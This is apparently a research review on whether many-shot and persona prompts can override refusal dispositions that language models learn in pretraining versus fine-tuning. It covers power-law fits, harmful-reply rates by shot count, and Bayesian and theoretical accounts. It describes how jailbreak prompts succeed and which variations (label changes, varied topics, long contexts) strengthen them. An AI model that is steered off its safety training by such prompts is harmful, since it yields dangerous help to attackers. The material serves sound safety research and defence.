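# Can prompts override dispositions that a language model learned in pretraining? Evidence from many-shot and persona prompts

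## Training stages, learned dispositions and the prompts that test them

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers turn it into an assistant through several rounds of training. During training it acquires dispositions, which are stable tendencies to respond in a certain way, such as refusing to help with a crime, when nothing in the prompt discourages it. A user can try to override a disposition without altering the model, by filling the prompt with examples of an assistant that behaves otherwise or by telling the model to play a character who would. Prompts that defeat safety training this way are called jailbreaks. Most research on them concerns refusals that developers added late, in the fine-tuning that follows the main training run. It is much less clear whether prompts can override a disposition learned in the main run as easily.

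### One model, stage by stage

The training of Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is easy to trace because its developers released the data and intermediate versions for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, in which the 32-billion-parameter version learned to predict about 5.5 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words) of mostly web text and academic papers. In midtraining, the model trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering. It then trained on a similar quantity of text that included many long documents, so that it could take in longer prompts. The result is a base model, which continues text well but has not yet been tuned to be an assistant.

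In post-training, the Olmo team first fine-tuned the base model on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse replies (preference tuning). Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that pass a check. Training the base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. For the previous generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the first stage of base-model training alone used 90 to 95 percent of the base model's training computation.

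A model can learn to refuse requests at any of these stages. Pretraining text contains people who turn down requests, fiction about loyal and treacherous machines, and a good deal of writing about chatbots. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the examples of chatbots in that text are overwhelmingly well behaved, while expert discussion of them focuses on how easily they are jailbroken. So pretraining already shapes what a base model predicts an "AI assistant" will do next. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws from when a prompt tells it to act as a given character. Alignment pretraining means choosing, adding or rewriting pretraining text to shift that distribution.

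Midtraining gives developers a second chance to shape a model's dispositions. The Olmo team deliberately included instruction data in this stage, and such data can contain examples of an assistant refusing requests. Developers can also use ordinary prose. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment midtraining as further training of a base model on documents that look like pretraining text and have no user and assistant turns, but contain facts, rules or motives meant to guide later behaviour.

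Developers usually teach refusal directly only in post-training, and they use a small amount of data to do it. Tice and colleagues reused the Olmo 3 conversation data for their own models, training on 2.15 million conversations, about 150,000 of them on safety, and then on 270,000 preference pairs, 26,000 of them on safety.

The effects of these training stages can be hard to separate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports on models whose pretraining included, from the first token, text meant to instil a particular character. At the end of pretraining, the model trained on this text scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Most of the difference appeared only after fine-tuning that tied the assistant to that character. A disposition learned in pretraining may therefore not show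 until post-training brings it out, so when a finished assistant refuses a request, it is hard to tell which stage caused the refusal.

### Why pretraining might leave the deeper mark

The usual argument starts from quantity. If a model learned from trillions of tokens before anyone showed it a refusal, the late lesson looks like a thin layer over a thick one. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, turned this intuition into a theorem and a set of experiments. They treat a language model as a compression program, since a model that predicts a dataset well needs few bits to encode it. Suppose such a model has learned from a large pretraining set D1 and a small alignment set D2, and someone then trains it on a still smaller set D3 that fits neither. The fit to both earlier sets gets worse. Under the theorem's assumptions, though, the fit to D2 gets worse faster,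 by a factor of the order of

k = |D1| / |D2|,

the ratio of the two sizes. Their analogy is a pair of springs joined end to end. Pull on the pair and the stiff spring hardly stretches, while the soft one gives. Dataset size plays the part of stiffness. For the models of Tice and colleagues, with 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning, k would be near 140, although the theorem fixes only the order of growth and leaves the constant open.

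Ji and colleagues call the resulting behaviour elasticity, and they looked for two signs of it. The first is resistance, meaning that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution. They fine-tuned three Llama base models, saved versions along the way, and then trained earlier versions on the replies of later ones (forward) and later versions on the replies of earlier ones (back). Training loss was lower going back in every pairing, though the margin varied a lot. For Llama 2 7B, the loss was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward on a general instruction dataset, but 0.1719 and 0.1721 on a truthfulness dataset. Replies from an earlier version might also be easier to predict, in which case a lower loss would be weak evidence of a pull towards pretraining.

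To test for the second sign, rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models had returned close to their pretrained distribution. Rebound increased with model size, across Qwen models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with the length of pretraining, across versions of TinyLlama taken at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses elasticity to explain why some fine-tuning examples damage alignment more than others.

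If models fall back on what pretraining taught them, it is reasonable to infer that teaching refusal there would make them fall back on refusing, but Ji and colleagues did not test this. The models they studied reverted to ordinary pretrained behaviour, and their pretraining had not included deliberate lessons in good conduct. Their theorem also concerns the amount of data, not its order, so it doesn't support the idea that early lessons stick because they are early. The aligned share of a pretraining corpus may be tiny (about 1% in the study by Tice and colleagues), and a model that reverts to its pretraining reverts to all of it, including depictions of bad conduct. Ji and colleagues also note that their theory assumes a particular shape for the distribution of data, and that cost kept them from testing elasticity across the whole of pretraining and alignment.

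Baines and colleagues found that a small number of fine-tuning examples can largely override a disposition learned in midtraining. They invented a task, assigning ships to trade routes, and midtrained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when this reduces profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the same ship satisfied both the charter and the profit motive. When the two conflicted in testing, the model chose the charter's ship 90% of the time, but only 13% of the time if 164 of the fine-tuning examples had been replaced with ones that favoured profit over the charter. In conversation, though, it still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. The effect was smaller in the reverse experiment, where midtraining instilled a profit motive and the replacement examples favoured the charter: profit-driven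 choices fell from 92% to 46%.

These results count against a simple rule that the larger dataset wins. They don't show whether the rule holds for pretraining itself, because the 190 million tokens were about imaginary ships, while a pretrained disposition is spread through trillions of tokens on every subject. More fundamentally, both teams tried to dislodge a disposition by further training, which changes the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), whereas a prompt leaves the weights unchanged.

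### Examples and descriptions

Prompts change behaviour through in-context learning, and the change lasts only while the prompt is present. For example, if a prompt lists English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with an English word by itself, the model will continue with the French, though nothing in the prompt asks for a translation. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) use this example in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They also test models on a less familiar pattern, in which strings of ones and zeros are paired with strings of the words "evens" and "odds", and the model has to work out the rule from the pairs alone.

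A many-shot prompt applies the same process to behaviour that a model would normally avoid. It contains dozens or hundreds of "shots", each an example request and reply in which an assistant does the unwanted thing, and ends with a new request. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested prompts of up to 256 shots. In some, the assistant complied with dangerous requests, and in others it insulted people who had asked innocent questions. With only a handful of shots, safety-trained models normally still refused. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of that work for general readers, explains that the problem emerged as models began to accept longer inputs, from roughly 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million for some models within about a year.

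A persona prompt contains no examples, only a description of a character and an instruction to be that character. It can appear in the user's message or in the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. Post-training teaches models to treat the system prompt as authoritative. A description alone can change a model's behavior by drawing on what the model learned in training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, even though the prompt supplied only the name and the training data never showed Pangolin speaking German.

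Many-shot and persona prompts both give the model evidence that the assistant in this text is not the usual one. With a many-shot prompt, an experimenter can add examples one at a time and measure how the behaviour changes, whereas a persona description has no natural unit to count.

Marks and colleagues also give the main reason to expect prompts to work equally well on early and late dispositions. They argue that pretraining produces a predictor that can simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, but the model remains a predictor. Everything in the prompt is then evidence about how the Assistant will continue. This seems to imply that the strength of the model's starting expectation matters but its origin does not, so a refusal learned in pretraining and an equally firm one learned in fine-tuning should yield to the same amount of contrary evidence.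 Ackerman and Panickssery come close to asserting this when they write that the many-shot effect is "not contingent on any particular prompt formatting or training regimen", because it appeared in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta. But those models differ in many ways at once, so their shared weakness cannot show what a change in pretraining alone would do.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes the examples in a prompt as something like a small, temporary fine-tuning that happens while the model reads. If that were accurate, the results on reversion and on the ship charter would apply more or less directly to prompts. But this interpretation depends on a first-order approximation, so for now it is safer to treat resistance to fine-tuning and resistance to prompts as separate properties.

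### Measuring a reply that almost never comes

The obvious measure of whether a prompt has worked is the harmful response rate, which is the share of many sampled replies that a classifier or another model judges harmful. This rate is what matters to anyone deploying a model, but it is poor at detecting changes when harmful replies are rare. If the chance of a harmful reply rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand as examples are added to the prompt, it has increased a hundredfold, yet a researcher who samples a thousand replies at each point will most likely see no harmful ones at either.

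Anil and colleagues therefore rely mainly on negative log-likelihood, or NLL. Instead of waiting for a harmful reply, the researcher takes one already written and reads off the probability that the model gives to it. With n example requests q and replies a in the prompt, followed by a final request q\* and its harmful reply a\*, the measure is

NLL = E[ −log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*) ],

where E stands for the average over many final requests and many random draws of examples. Lower values mean that the harmful reply is more likely. With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a million gives an NLL of 13.8 and one in ten thousand gives 9.2, a difference that is plain to see while the harmful response rate still reads zero.

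NLL measures how likely the model is to produce one particular wording, but a harmful answer can be worded in countless ways. If the model gives each token of a 100-token reply a probability of one half, the reply has an NLL of about 69. The model will almost never produce that exact text, even if it is almost certain to produce something equally harmful. The useful information is therefore the change in NLL for the same replies as the prompt grows, and researchers still need to sample replies to learn at what NLL the harm begins. They also need access to the model's probabilities, and Anil and colleagues left Google DeepMind's models out of their comparison because those models did not provide it.

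When Anil and colleagues plotted NLL against the number of shots, it fell as a power law. A disposition can resist this effect in two ways. It can make the harmful reply less likely at the start, so that more shots are needed to elicit it, or it can slow the decline, so that each added shot has less effect. Anthropic reported that fine-tuning a model to refuse many-shot prompts "merely delayed" the override, which is the first kind of protection, and a long enough prompt will overcome it. No published experiment appears to have plotted these curves for models that differ only in their pretraining, so it seems to be unknown whether alignment in pretraining slows the decline or only delays the override.

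## How harmful replies grow with the number of examples in the prompt

Most measurements of many-shot prompts come from assistants that have been through both pretraining and post-training, so they cannot isolate the effect of pretraining. They do show how the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful reply falls as the number of examples grows, and they give some evidence about what determines the slope.

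### Harmful replies from one example to 256

Anil and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and repeated some on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They used three test sets. The first contained requests that break developers' usage policies, such as requests for help with fraud or violence. The second contained yes/no questions that probe for traits like psychopathy and narcissism. The third contained 568 innocent questions, to which the unwanted reply was an insult. The researchers used Claude 2.0 to sort replies to the policy-breaking requests into refusals and potentially harmful answers. They had first checked its judgment against 2,000 hand-labelled examples, and it was right on about 98% of them.

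On those requests, Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies at the following rates, in percent:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

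Every figure is a multiple of 1/256, so each rate is probably based on 256 replies, and 0.4% would be one harmful reply. With eight shots or fewer, the model refused almost every time. Most of the change came after 16 shots. The longest prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and Anil and colleagues saw no plateau by that point. However, the rate for discriminatory content rose by only three percentage points over the last step, a difference of about eight replies that could be noise.

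On the other two test sets, unwanted replies became common after fewer shots or reached higher rates. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about eight shots, and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the questions about psychopathy, all five models gave the unwanted answer nearly every time once the prompt held around 128 shots. The psychopathy result is the least alarming of the three, because the model only has to pick one of two words, and over a hundred examples have shown it which one comes next. Answering a dangerous request takes more than copying a tone or a word, and the rates of harmful answers to those requests were still well below 100% at 205 shots.

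A separate group within the same team repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of 200 requests, compared with 2% for the best earlier method that needs only ordinary access to a model. GPT-4 judged the replies this time, and it agreed with HarmBench's own labels on 91% of a large sample. The 31% falls at the lower end of the table's range for 128 shots. This supports the earlier result, but only to a limited extent, because both groups worked in the same organisation and tested the same model. Anil and colleagues warn against treating a low rate in one HarmBench category as a sign of resistance, since the categories with the lowest rates supplied the fewest examples to the prompts.

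### The power law

The rates in the table stay near zero and then climb quickly, as if the model gave way at a threshold, but NLL is already falling while the rates are near zero. Anil and colleagues describe its fall with the equation

NLL(n) = C · n^(−α) + K,

where n is the number of shots and C, α and K are constants fitted to the measurements.

When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log C − α log n, which is a straight line on a log-log plot (one with logarithmic scales on both axes). C sets the line's height and is usually called the intercept, but it is the NLL with one example in the prompt, since the formula gives an infinite value at n = 0. The slope is −α. Each doubling of the number of examples multiplies the NLL by 2^(−α), a cut of 29% if α is 0.5 and 16% if α is 0.25. If K is greater than zero, the line bends as n grows and levels off at K, the floor.

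Rearranging the equation gives the number of shots that brings the NLL down to some target T:

n = (C / (T − K))^(1/α).

The example below uses T = 0.7, at which the model gives a particular reply a probability of about one half. The numbers are invented, but they show how differently the three constants protect a model.

| C (intercept) | α (slope) | K (floor) | Shots needed to reach 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
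| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | about 204 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 | about 816 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0 | about 41,600 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.35 | about 816 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.7 or more | no number is enough |

Doubling the intercept quadruples the number of shots, and halving the slope squares that number. A floor has little effect when it is far below the target but a large effect when it is close, because the number of shots depends on the gap between them. If each example took about 340 tokens, roughly the average in the longest prompts Anil and colleagues used, 816 shots would fit easily in a window of a million tokens, but the 41,600 shots would take about 14 million.

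Raising the intercept can still be a useful defence. Doubling C multiplies the number of shots needed for the override by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 but 1,024 when α is 0.1. When the slope is shallow, a modest rise in the intercept can therefore require more shots than fit in the model's context window. Anil and colleagues accept that raising the intercept might be enough for a deployed model with a limited window. But they worry that other changes to the prompt can lower the intercept again, and halving C divides the number of shots needed by the same factor.

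The target of 0.7 also makes sense only for very short replies, such as yes or no. Anil and colleagues sum the NLL over every token of the reply, so a full answer to a harmful request has an NLL in the hundreds. For long replies, a positive K is not by itself evidence of safety, because it may reflect only uncertainty about wording. NLL levels from different test sets are also not comparable.

The floor complicates the slope as well. When K is above zero, the gradient visible on a log-log plot is not α but

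α · C n^(−α) / (C n^(−α) + K),

which is α multiplied by the share of the NLL that further examples could still remove. If K is 400 and C is 100, a true exponent of 0.5 appears at one shot as a gradient of 0.1. Two models could learn from harmful examples at exactly the same speed and still produce lines of different steepness, simply because one has a higher floor. Anyone comparing models with different pretraining would have to rule this out before claiming that alignment had changed the slope.

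*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports a similar-looking power law, but it relates jailbreak success to the number of attempts at the same request, not the number of examples in one prompt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B does not follow this power law.

### What moves the intercept and what moves the slope

When Anil and colleagues changed the labels that mark who is speaking in the example conversations, the intercept on the insult test shifted but the slope stayed much the same. The altered prompts were if anything more effective, perhaps because safety fine-tuning had not covered conversations in that format. The researchers also found that the model's internal representations of unfamiliar labels came to resemble those of the usual ones over the first few exchanges, so the model had learned the new format from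 the prompt, as it learns other patterns.

Ackerman and Panickssery found something different on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They replaced the standard labels with made-up ones, as an attacker would have to do if a developer stripped the standard ones from users' messages. On insults, the slope stayed the same, in agreement with Anil and colleagues, but on three sets of harmful questions it became significantly flatter. The change eliminated successful overrides in three of the four test sets. So the claim that format moves only the intercept holds for the insult data, which both teams used, but may not hold much beyond it. Neither team tested whether a refusal learned in pretraining depends less on chat labels, as one might expect because those labels come into a model's training mostly with post-training.

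Model size appears to affect the slope. Anil and colleagues fitted separate curves to several models of different sizes in the Claude 2.0 family, all of which had been through reinforcement learning after pretraining. The larger models had larger exponents and tended to need fewer examples to reach a given chance of success. The researchers attribute this to larger models being better in general at learning from examples, an ability that many-shot prompts rely on.

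"Many-shot Jailbreaking" reports two further results that support that explanation. First, NLL also falls as a power law on harmless tasks. The paper measured this on six question-answering datasets, covering topics such as logic, trivia and common sense, using the base model from which Anthropic had made Claude 2.0. The pattern is therefore present before any post-training. Second, the slopes were similar across the four categories of policy-breaking request, even though their content differed greatly. If the slope depended mainly on how firmly a model had learned to refuse a given kind of request, it would probably vary more between discrimination and illegal goods.

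This suggests that the slope depends in good part on a general ability to learn from the prompt, which a model acquires in pretraining. If so, it would be hard for alignment pretraining to flatten the slope for harmful behaviour alone. A model that had become worse at learning from all examples would also have a flatter slope, but it would be less useful, and the change would not count as a firmer disposition. To show that a disposition had grown firmer, a researcher would need the harmful slope to flatten while the slope on harmless tasks stayed the same. Anil and colleagues doubt that this will be easy if models learn from harmful and harmless examples through the same mechanisms.

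The topics of the examples also affect how well the prompt works, at least for Claude 2.0. When the final request concerned deception and all the examples concerned discrimination, the prompt failed. When the examples came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as a prompt whose examples matched the request. In most other categories, the mismatch reduced the effect, although the harmful response rate still rose with the number of shots. The model seems to have generalized more broadly from varied examples than from similar ones. These experiments measured rates rather than NLL, so it is unclear whether variety lowers the intercept or steepens the slope.

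### How far to trust the fitted curves

The simple power law fails for very short prompts, since it gives no finite value when there are no examples at all. Anil and colleagues therefore also fitted what they call a bounded power law:

NLL(n) = C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K.

With no examples, the NLL is now C + K. The new constant, n_c, is roughly the number of shots at which the examples begin to have a noticeable effect. Far above that number, the curve becomes an ordinary power law whose intercept is C multiplied by n_c^α. This form separates two properties that the simple law combines: how unlikely the model is to give a harmful reply at the start (a larger C means less likely) and how many examples it takes before the model starts to shift (a larger n_c means more). Two models could refuse equally reliably with no examples and still need very different numbers of examples to override their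 refusals.

The bounded law gave an accurate fit on the psychopathy questions even for small n, but Anil and colleagues admit that an extra constant might be the only reason. They found better support for the form on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. There they could extend it to a double scaling law that covers the number of shots n and the number of parameters N together:

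NLL(n, N) = A · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + B · (1 + N/N_c)^(−β).

The first term is the bounded law without its floor, and the second is the floor, which falls as models get larger. The same six constants fitted models of up to 52 billion parameters.

In this equation the exponent α doesn't depend on model size, which seems to conflict with the finding that larger models have steeper slopes. Differences in the floor may explain part of this. If larger models have lower floors, their lines will look steeper on a log-log plot even when α is the same for all of them, and an error in fitting the floor will show up as a difference in α. But the floor can't explain everything, because Anil and colleagues found that the double law does not hold for the psychopathy questions. For harmful behaviour, model size may still affect α. These fits also used models from an older family than Claude 2.0, so the two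 sets of results describe different models.

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared four of the equations, including the simple and bounded power laws and one derived from Bayesian statistics. They fitted each equation to results from seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. For each model and dataset they built 50 many-shot prompts, and they discarded the last tenth of the context window because many models perform worse there. The average error (relative to the average value) ranged only from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences between equations were not statistically significant, so measurements like these cannot settle which equation is right.

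The choice of equation matters a great deal for prediction, however. Arora and colleagues also trained small models on artificial data and fitted each equation to the resulting curves. When they used all of the points, the errors were nearly identical, between 0.027 and 0.028, with the bounded power law fitting slightly better than the simple one. They then fitted the equations to only the first 5% of the points on each curve and predicted the rest. The prediction error was 0.049 for the Bayesian equation, 0.062 for the simple power law and 0.114 for the bounded one.

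This problem affects the floor, K, most, because K describes the curve at high shot counts and an experiment may cover only low ones. Suppose one invented model has C = 2, α = 0.2 and no floor, and another has C = 2.04, α = 0.57 and a floor of 0.7. Their NLLs are never more than 3% apart between 8 and 48 shots, yet the first model's NLL falls to 0.7 at about 190 shots, while the second's always stays above 0.7. Their exponents also differ almost threefold, so an experiment with few shots may fail to identify both the slope and the floor.

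Ackerman and Panickssery reproduced the downward trend on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with at most 48 shots, the most they could reliably fit in the 8,192 tokens they allowed, and then projected one of their curves to about 256. Anil and colleagues covered a longer range but reported no error bars, explaining that they were describing trends rather than precise values. They also reused most of the same examples from one prompt length to the next, which reduces noise between neighbouring points but makes those points less independent. A smooth curve is therefore weaker evidence for a particular equation than it looks.

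### Measurements on later models

Later studies that measure NLL broadly agree with the original one. *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, with prompts in Italian, NLL fell in every model as the number of shots rose, with clear diminishing returns, consistent with a power law. The share of unsafe replies mostly rose, but for Gemma 2B it unexpectedly dropped at 32 shots, even though NLL continued to fall. This may be because a small model handles long prompts poorly and produces nonsense, which does not count as a harmful reply.

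Measured rates of harmful replies are much less regular. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They used 50 clearly harmful requests, repeated each experiment five times with the examples in a different order, and had GPT-4o judge the replies. The success rate often rose early, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length. They also filled prompts of the same length with different numbers of examples, and found that success depended mostly on length. Varying the topics gave no consistent advantage. Kim and colleagues suggest that their examples, which came from public datasets, may have been less novel to the models than those Anil and colleagues generated.

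Their most surprising result is that prompts filled with harmless material often weakened refusals as much as prompts filled with harmful examples, and in Llama models sometimes more. Learning from examples doesn't easily explain this, because the harmless material contained no harmful behavior to learn. It looks more like a general failure of safety training in very long prompts. If so, part of the increase that the power law relates to the number of shots may be due to prompt length, since the two grow together when examples are of similar size.

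Length cannot explain everything, though. In the experiment on topics, prompts full of examples about discrimination failed on Claude 2.0, while the same number of more varied examples succeeded. Most of the experiments by Kim and colleagues also included an instruction that pushed the model to comply. When a safe instruction replaced it, the early peak largely disappeared, leaving mainly the rise near the maximum length. Their results therefore reflect the combined effect of examples and instructions, and do not contradict a law about the NLL of replies to prompts made only of examples.

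*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) includes a more recent test, with up to 256 shots on HarmBench. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmfulness climbed sharply between 8 and 32 shots and then levelled off. The climb resembles Claude 2.0's, but the plateau came much earlier. A plateau in a harmfulness score need not mean that K is high, because scores have a maximum and NLL may keep falling after a score stops rising.

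The same study also tested copies of its models with some weights removed. As the number of examples grew, the StrongREJECT harmfulness scores of two altered Qwen models stayed flat, while those of the unaltered models rose. This looks like the protection that a flatter slope would give, though StrongREJECT does not measure NLL. Two other measures did not reliably distinguish the altered models from the originals. One of them records whether a reply contains harmful material, so it can count replies in which a damaged model repeats text from hundreds of harmful exchanges without answering the request. Other studies of long many-shot prompts could have the same problem if their automatic judges look only for harmful content.

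These later measurements mostly concern small open models released in 2024, so they are a poor guide to the best assistants of 2026. Developers have also changed their defences. Kim and colleagues note that Meta reported using supervised fine-tuning to make Llama 3.1 more resistant to many-shot prompts, and Anil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Anthropic had already put some mitigations in place. One mitigation that Anil and colleagues tested modifies the prompt before the model reads it. With 205 shots on deceptive requests, adding a plain warning before and after the prompt cut the success rate from 61% to 2%, whereas adding 20 examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. A few sentences of description outweighed 205 examples, so the number of examples alone may not determine how a model behaves. A commercial assistant can also resist many-shot prompts because of safeguards outside the model,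 whatever dispositions the model itself has.

Comparing sizes of Claude 2.0 involves fewer confounders than comparing different developers' models, but it still cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, because size affects both what a model learns in pretraining and how it responds to fine-tuning.

Kim and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. The base model was more vulnerable to harmful examples than the tuned model, but it was robust to harmless examples, which the tuned model resisted less well. It may be that the base model follows whatever pattern the prompt contains, good or bad, and that tuning adds refusals that weaken over a long prompt. But the comparison doesn't show whether a disposition from pretraining is harder to override, because both models had the same pretraining. Testing that would require models with different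 pretraining and the same later training.

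## Theories of how examples outweigh a learned disposition

A power law describes how the NLL of a harmful reply falls as examples accumulate, but does not explain why. Most theories treat the model as if it infers which of several characters is speaking, with each example as a piece of evidence. Marks and colleagues described prompts similarly, but without equations. With the equations, researchers can separate the ways pretraining could make a disposition harder to override, and can show that some of these look alike on the plots they usually draw.

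### Weighing two characters

Suppose a model can continue a conversation as one of two characters, one that refuses harmful requests and one that complies with them. With no examples in the prompt, the complying character is much less likely than the refusing one. The ratio of their probabilities is the prior odds.

By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies these odds by a ratio: the probability of that exchange if the complying character is speaking, divided by its probability if the refusing character is. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If all examples are about equally informative, then

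L(n) = L(0) + n · d,

where L(n) is the logarithm of the odds after n examples and d is the evidence that each example adds. The unit of evidence is the nat, which belongs to natural logarithms. An example worth 0.1 nats is about 10.5% more probable from the complying character than from the refusing one.

If the complying character always gives the harmful reply and the refusing character never does, the chance of a harmful reply is

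P(n) = 1 / (1 + exp(−L(n))),

an S-shaped curve that passes one half when L(n) reaches zero. The examples have then exactly cancelled the prior, which happens after −L(0)/d of them.

Prior odds of one in a million have a natural logarithm of −13.8, so at 0.1 nats per shot it takes about 138 shots to cancel them. Prior odds of one in a billion take about 207. Each shot adds the same amount of evidence, but the change in behavior looks sudden. With the one-in-a-million prior, the chance of a harmful reply is 1% after 92 shots, 50% after 138 and 99% after 184. These figures and those in the next table are calculated from invented numbers, not measured on any model.

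### Three things that pretraining could change

Alignment pretraining could lower the prior odds of the complying character. The override would then take more examples, but each example would shift the log odds as much as before. If each example adds 0.1 nats, cutting the prior odds a thousandfold subtracts 6.9 nats and so requires 69 more examples, whatever the starting odds.

It could also change how much evidence each example carries, and so how quickly the examples override the disposition. Halving the evidence per example doubles the number of shots needed, whatever the prior. But alignment may not reduce the evidence, which depends on how differently the two characters behave. Training that makes the refusing character more consistent may make each contrary example stronger evidence. If the complying character answers a given harmful request 90% of the time and the refusing character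 1% of the time, one answered request provides 4.5 nats of evidence. If the refusing character answers only once in 10,000 times, the same example provides 9.1 nats. To reduce the evidence, pretraining would have to make bad replies less predictive of what comes next, perhaps through text in which an assistant often returns to refusing after a lapse.

The third possibility is that pretraining leaves the model with no fully complying character to switch to. If the most compliant character available answers a request only 5% of the time, no number of examples can raise the rate above 5%. For a one-word answer, the NLL would level off at a floor of about 3.0. Such a floor may be hard to build, because models can also learn unfamiliar patterns from the prompt alone, so a model without a complying character might still assemble one from the examples.

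The table applies each change separately to the model with one-in-a-million odds and 0.1 nats per shot.

| Change | Shots until the characters are equally likely | Fall in NLL per added shot, at 64 shots | Exponent on a log-log plot, at 64 shots | Highest possible harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 100% |
| Prior odds cut to one in a billion | 207 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 100% |
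| Evidence halved to 0.05 nats | 276 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Complying character answers only 5% of the time | 138 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 5% |

The last row keeps the evidence fixed for simplicity, though a character that rarely complies would probably also make each harmful example weaker evidence.

The exponents in the table show why "slope" is ambiguous. Well before the crossover, the NLL is almost equal to −L(n), so on ordinary axes it falls in a straight line by d nats per shot. On a log-log plot, the gradient is n · d divided by the NLL, so it depends on how high the NLL is as well as how fast it falls. A lower prior raises the NLL and therefore flattens the log-log line, even though each example still lowers the NLL by d nats. A log-log line through the NLLs at 8 and 64 shots has an exponent of 0.27 for the one-in-a-million prior and 0.16 for the one-in-a-billion prior.

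A researcher who compared only the fitted exponents of two models might conclude that alignment in pretraining had slowed the override, when it had just lowered the prior. Plotting log-odds against the number of shots would avoid this mistake. Parallel lines would mean that only the prior differs, and different slopes would mean that the evidence from each shot differs. Yes/no questions suit this method best because the researcher can read off the probabilities of both answers.

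### Why a long enough prompt can elicit almost any behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the same idea into a theorem. They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture,

P = w · P₋ + (1 − w) · P₊,

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and w is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Every sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

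The theorem needs two more assumptions. Sentences from P₋ must have an average score of γ or lower, with γ below zero, whatever prompt comes before them. Text drawn from P₋ must also go on favouring P₋ over P₊ by more than β nats per sentence on average, however long the text becomes. It follows that there is a prompt of

(1/β) · (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε, for any ε above zero. Apart from the two extra terms, which provide a safety margin, this is the crossover formula again, with β in place of the evidence per shot. Making P₋ a thousand times less likely adds only 6.9/β sentences.

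Wolf and colleagues say the result applies to any behaviour that the model has a non-zero probability of showing. That condition alone excludes almost nothing, because a standard language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability. The assumptions about P₋ are more restrictive. They require the harmful text to come from something like a persistent character that behaves badly under every prompt and stays distinguishable from the good one indefinitely. Removing harmful material from pretraining could hardly bring w to zero, but it might leave no component that meets these conditions, and then the theorem would not apply. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, and it does not guarantee that the prompt will fit in the model's context window. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail.

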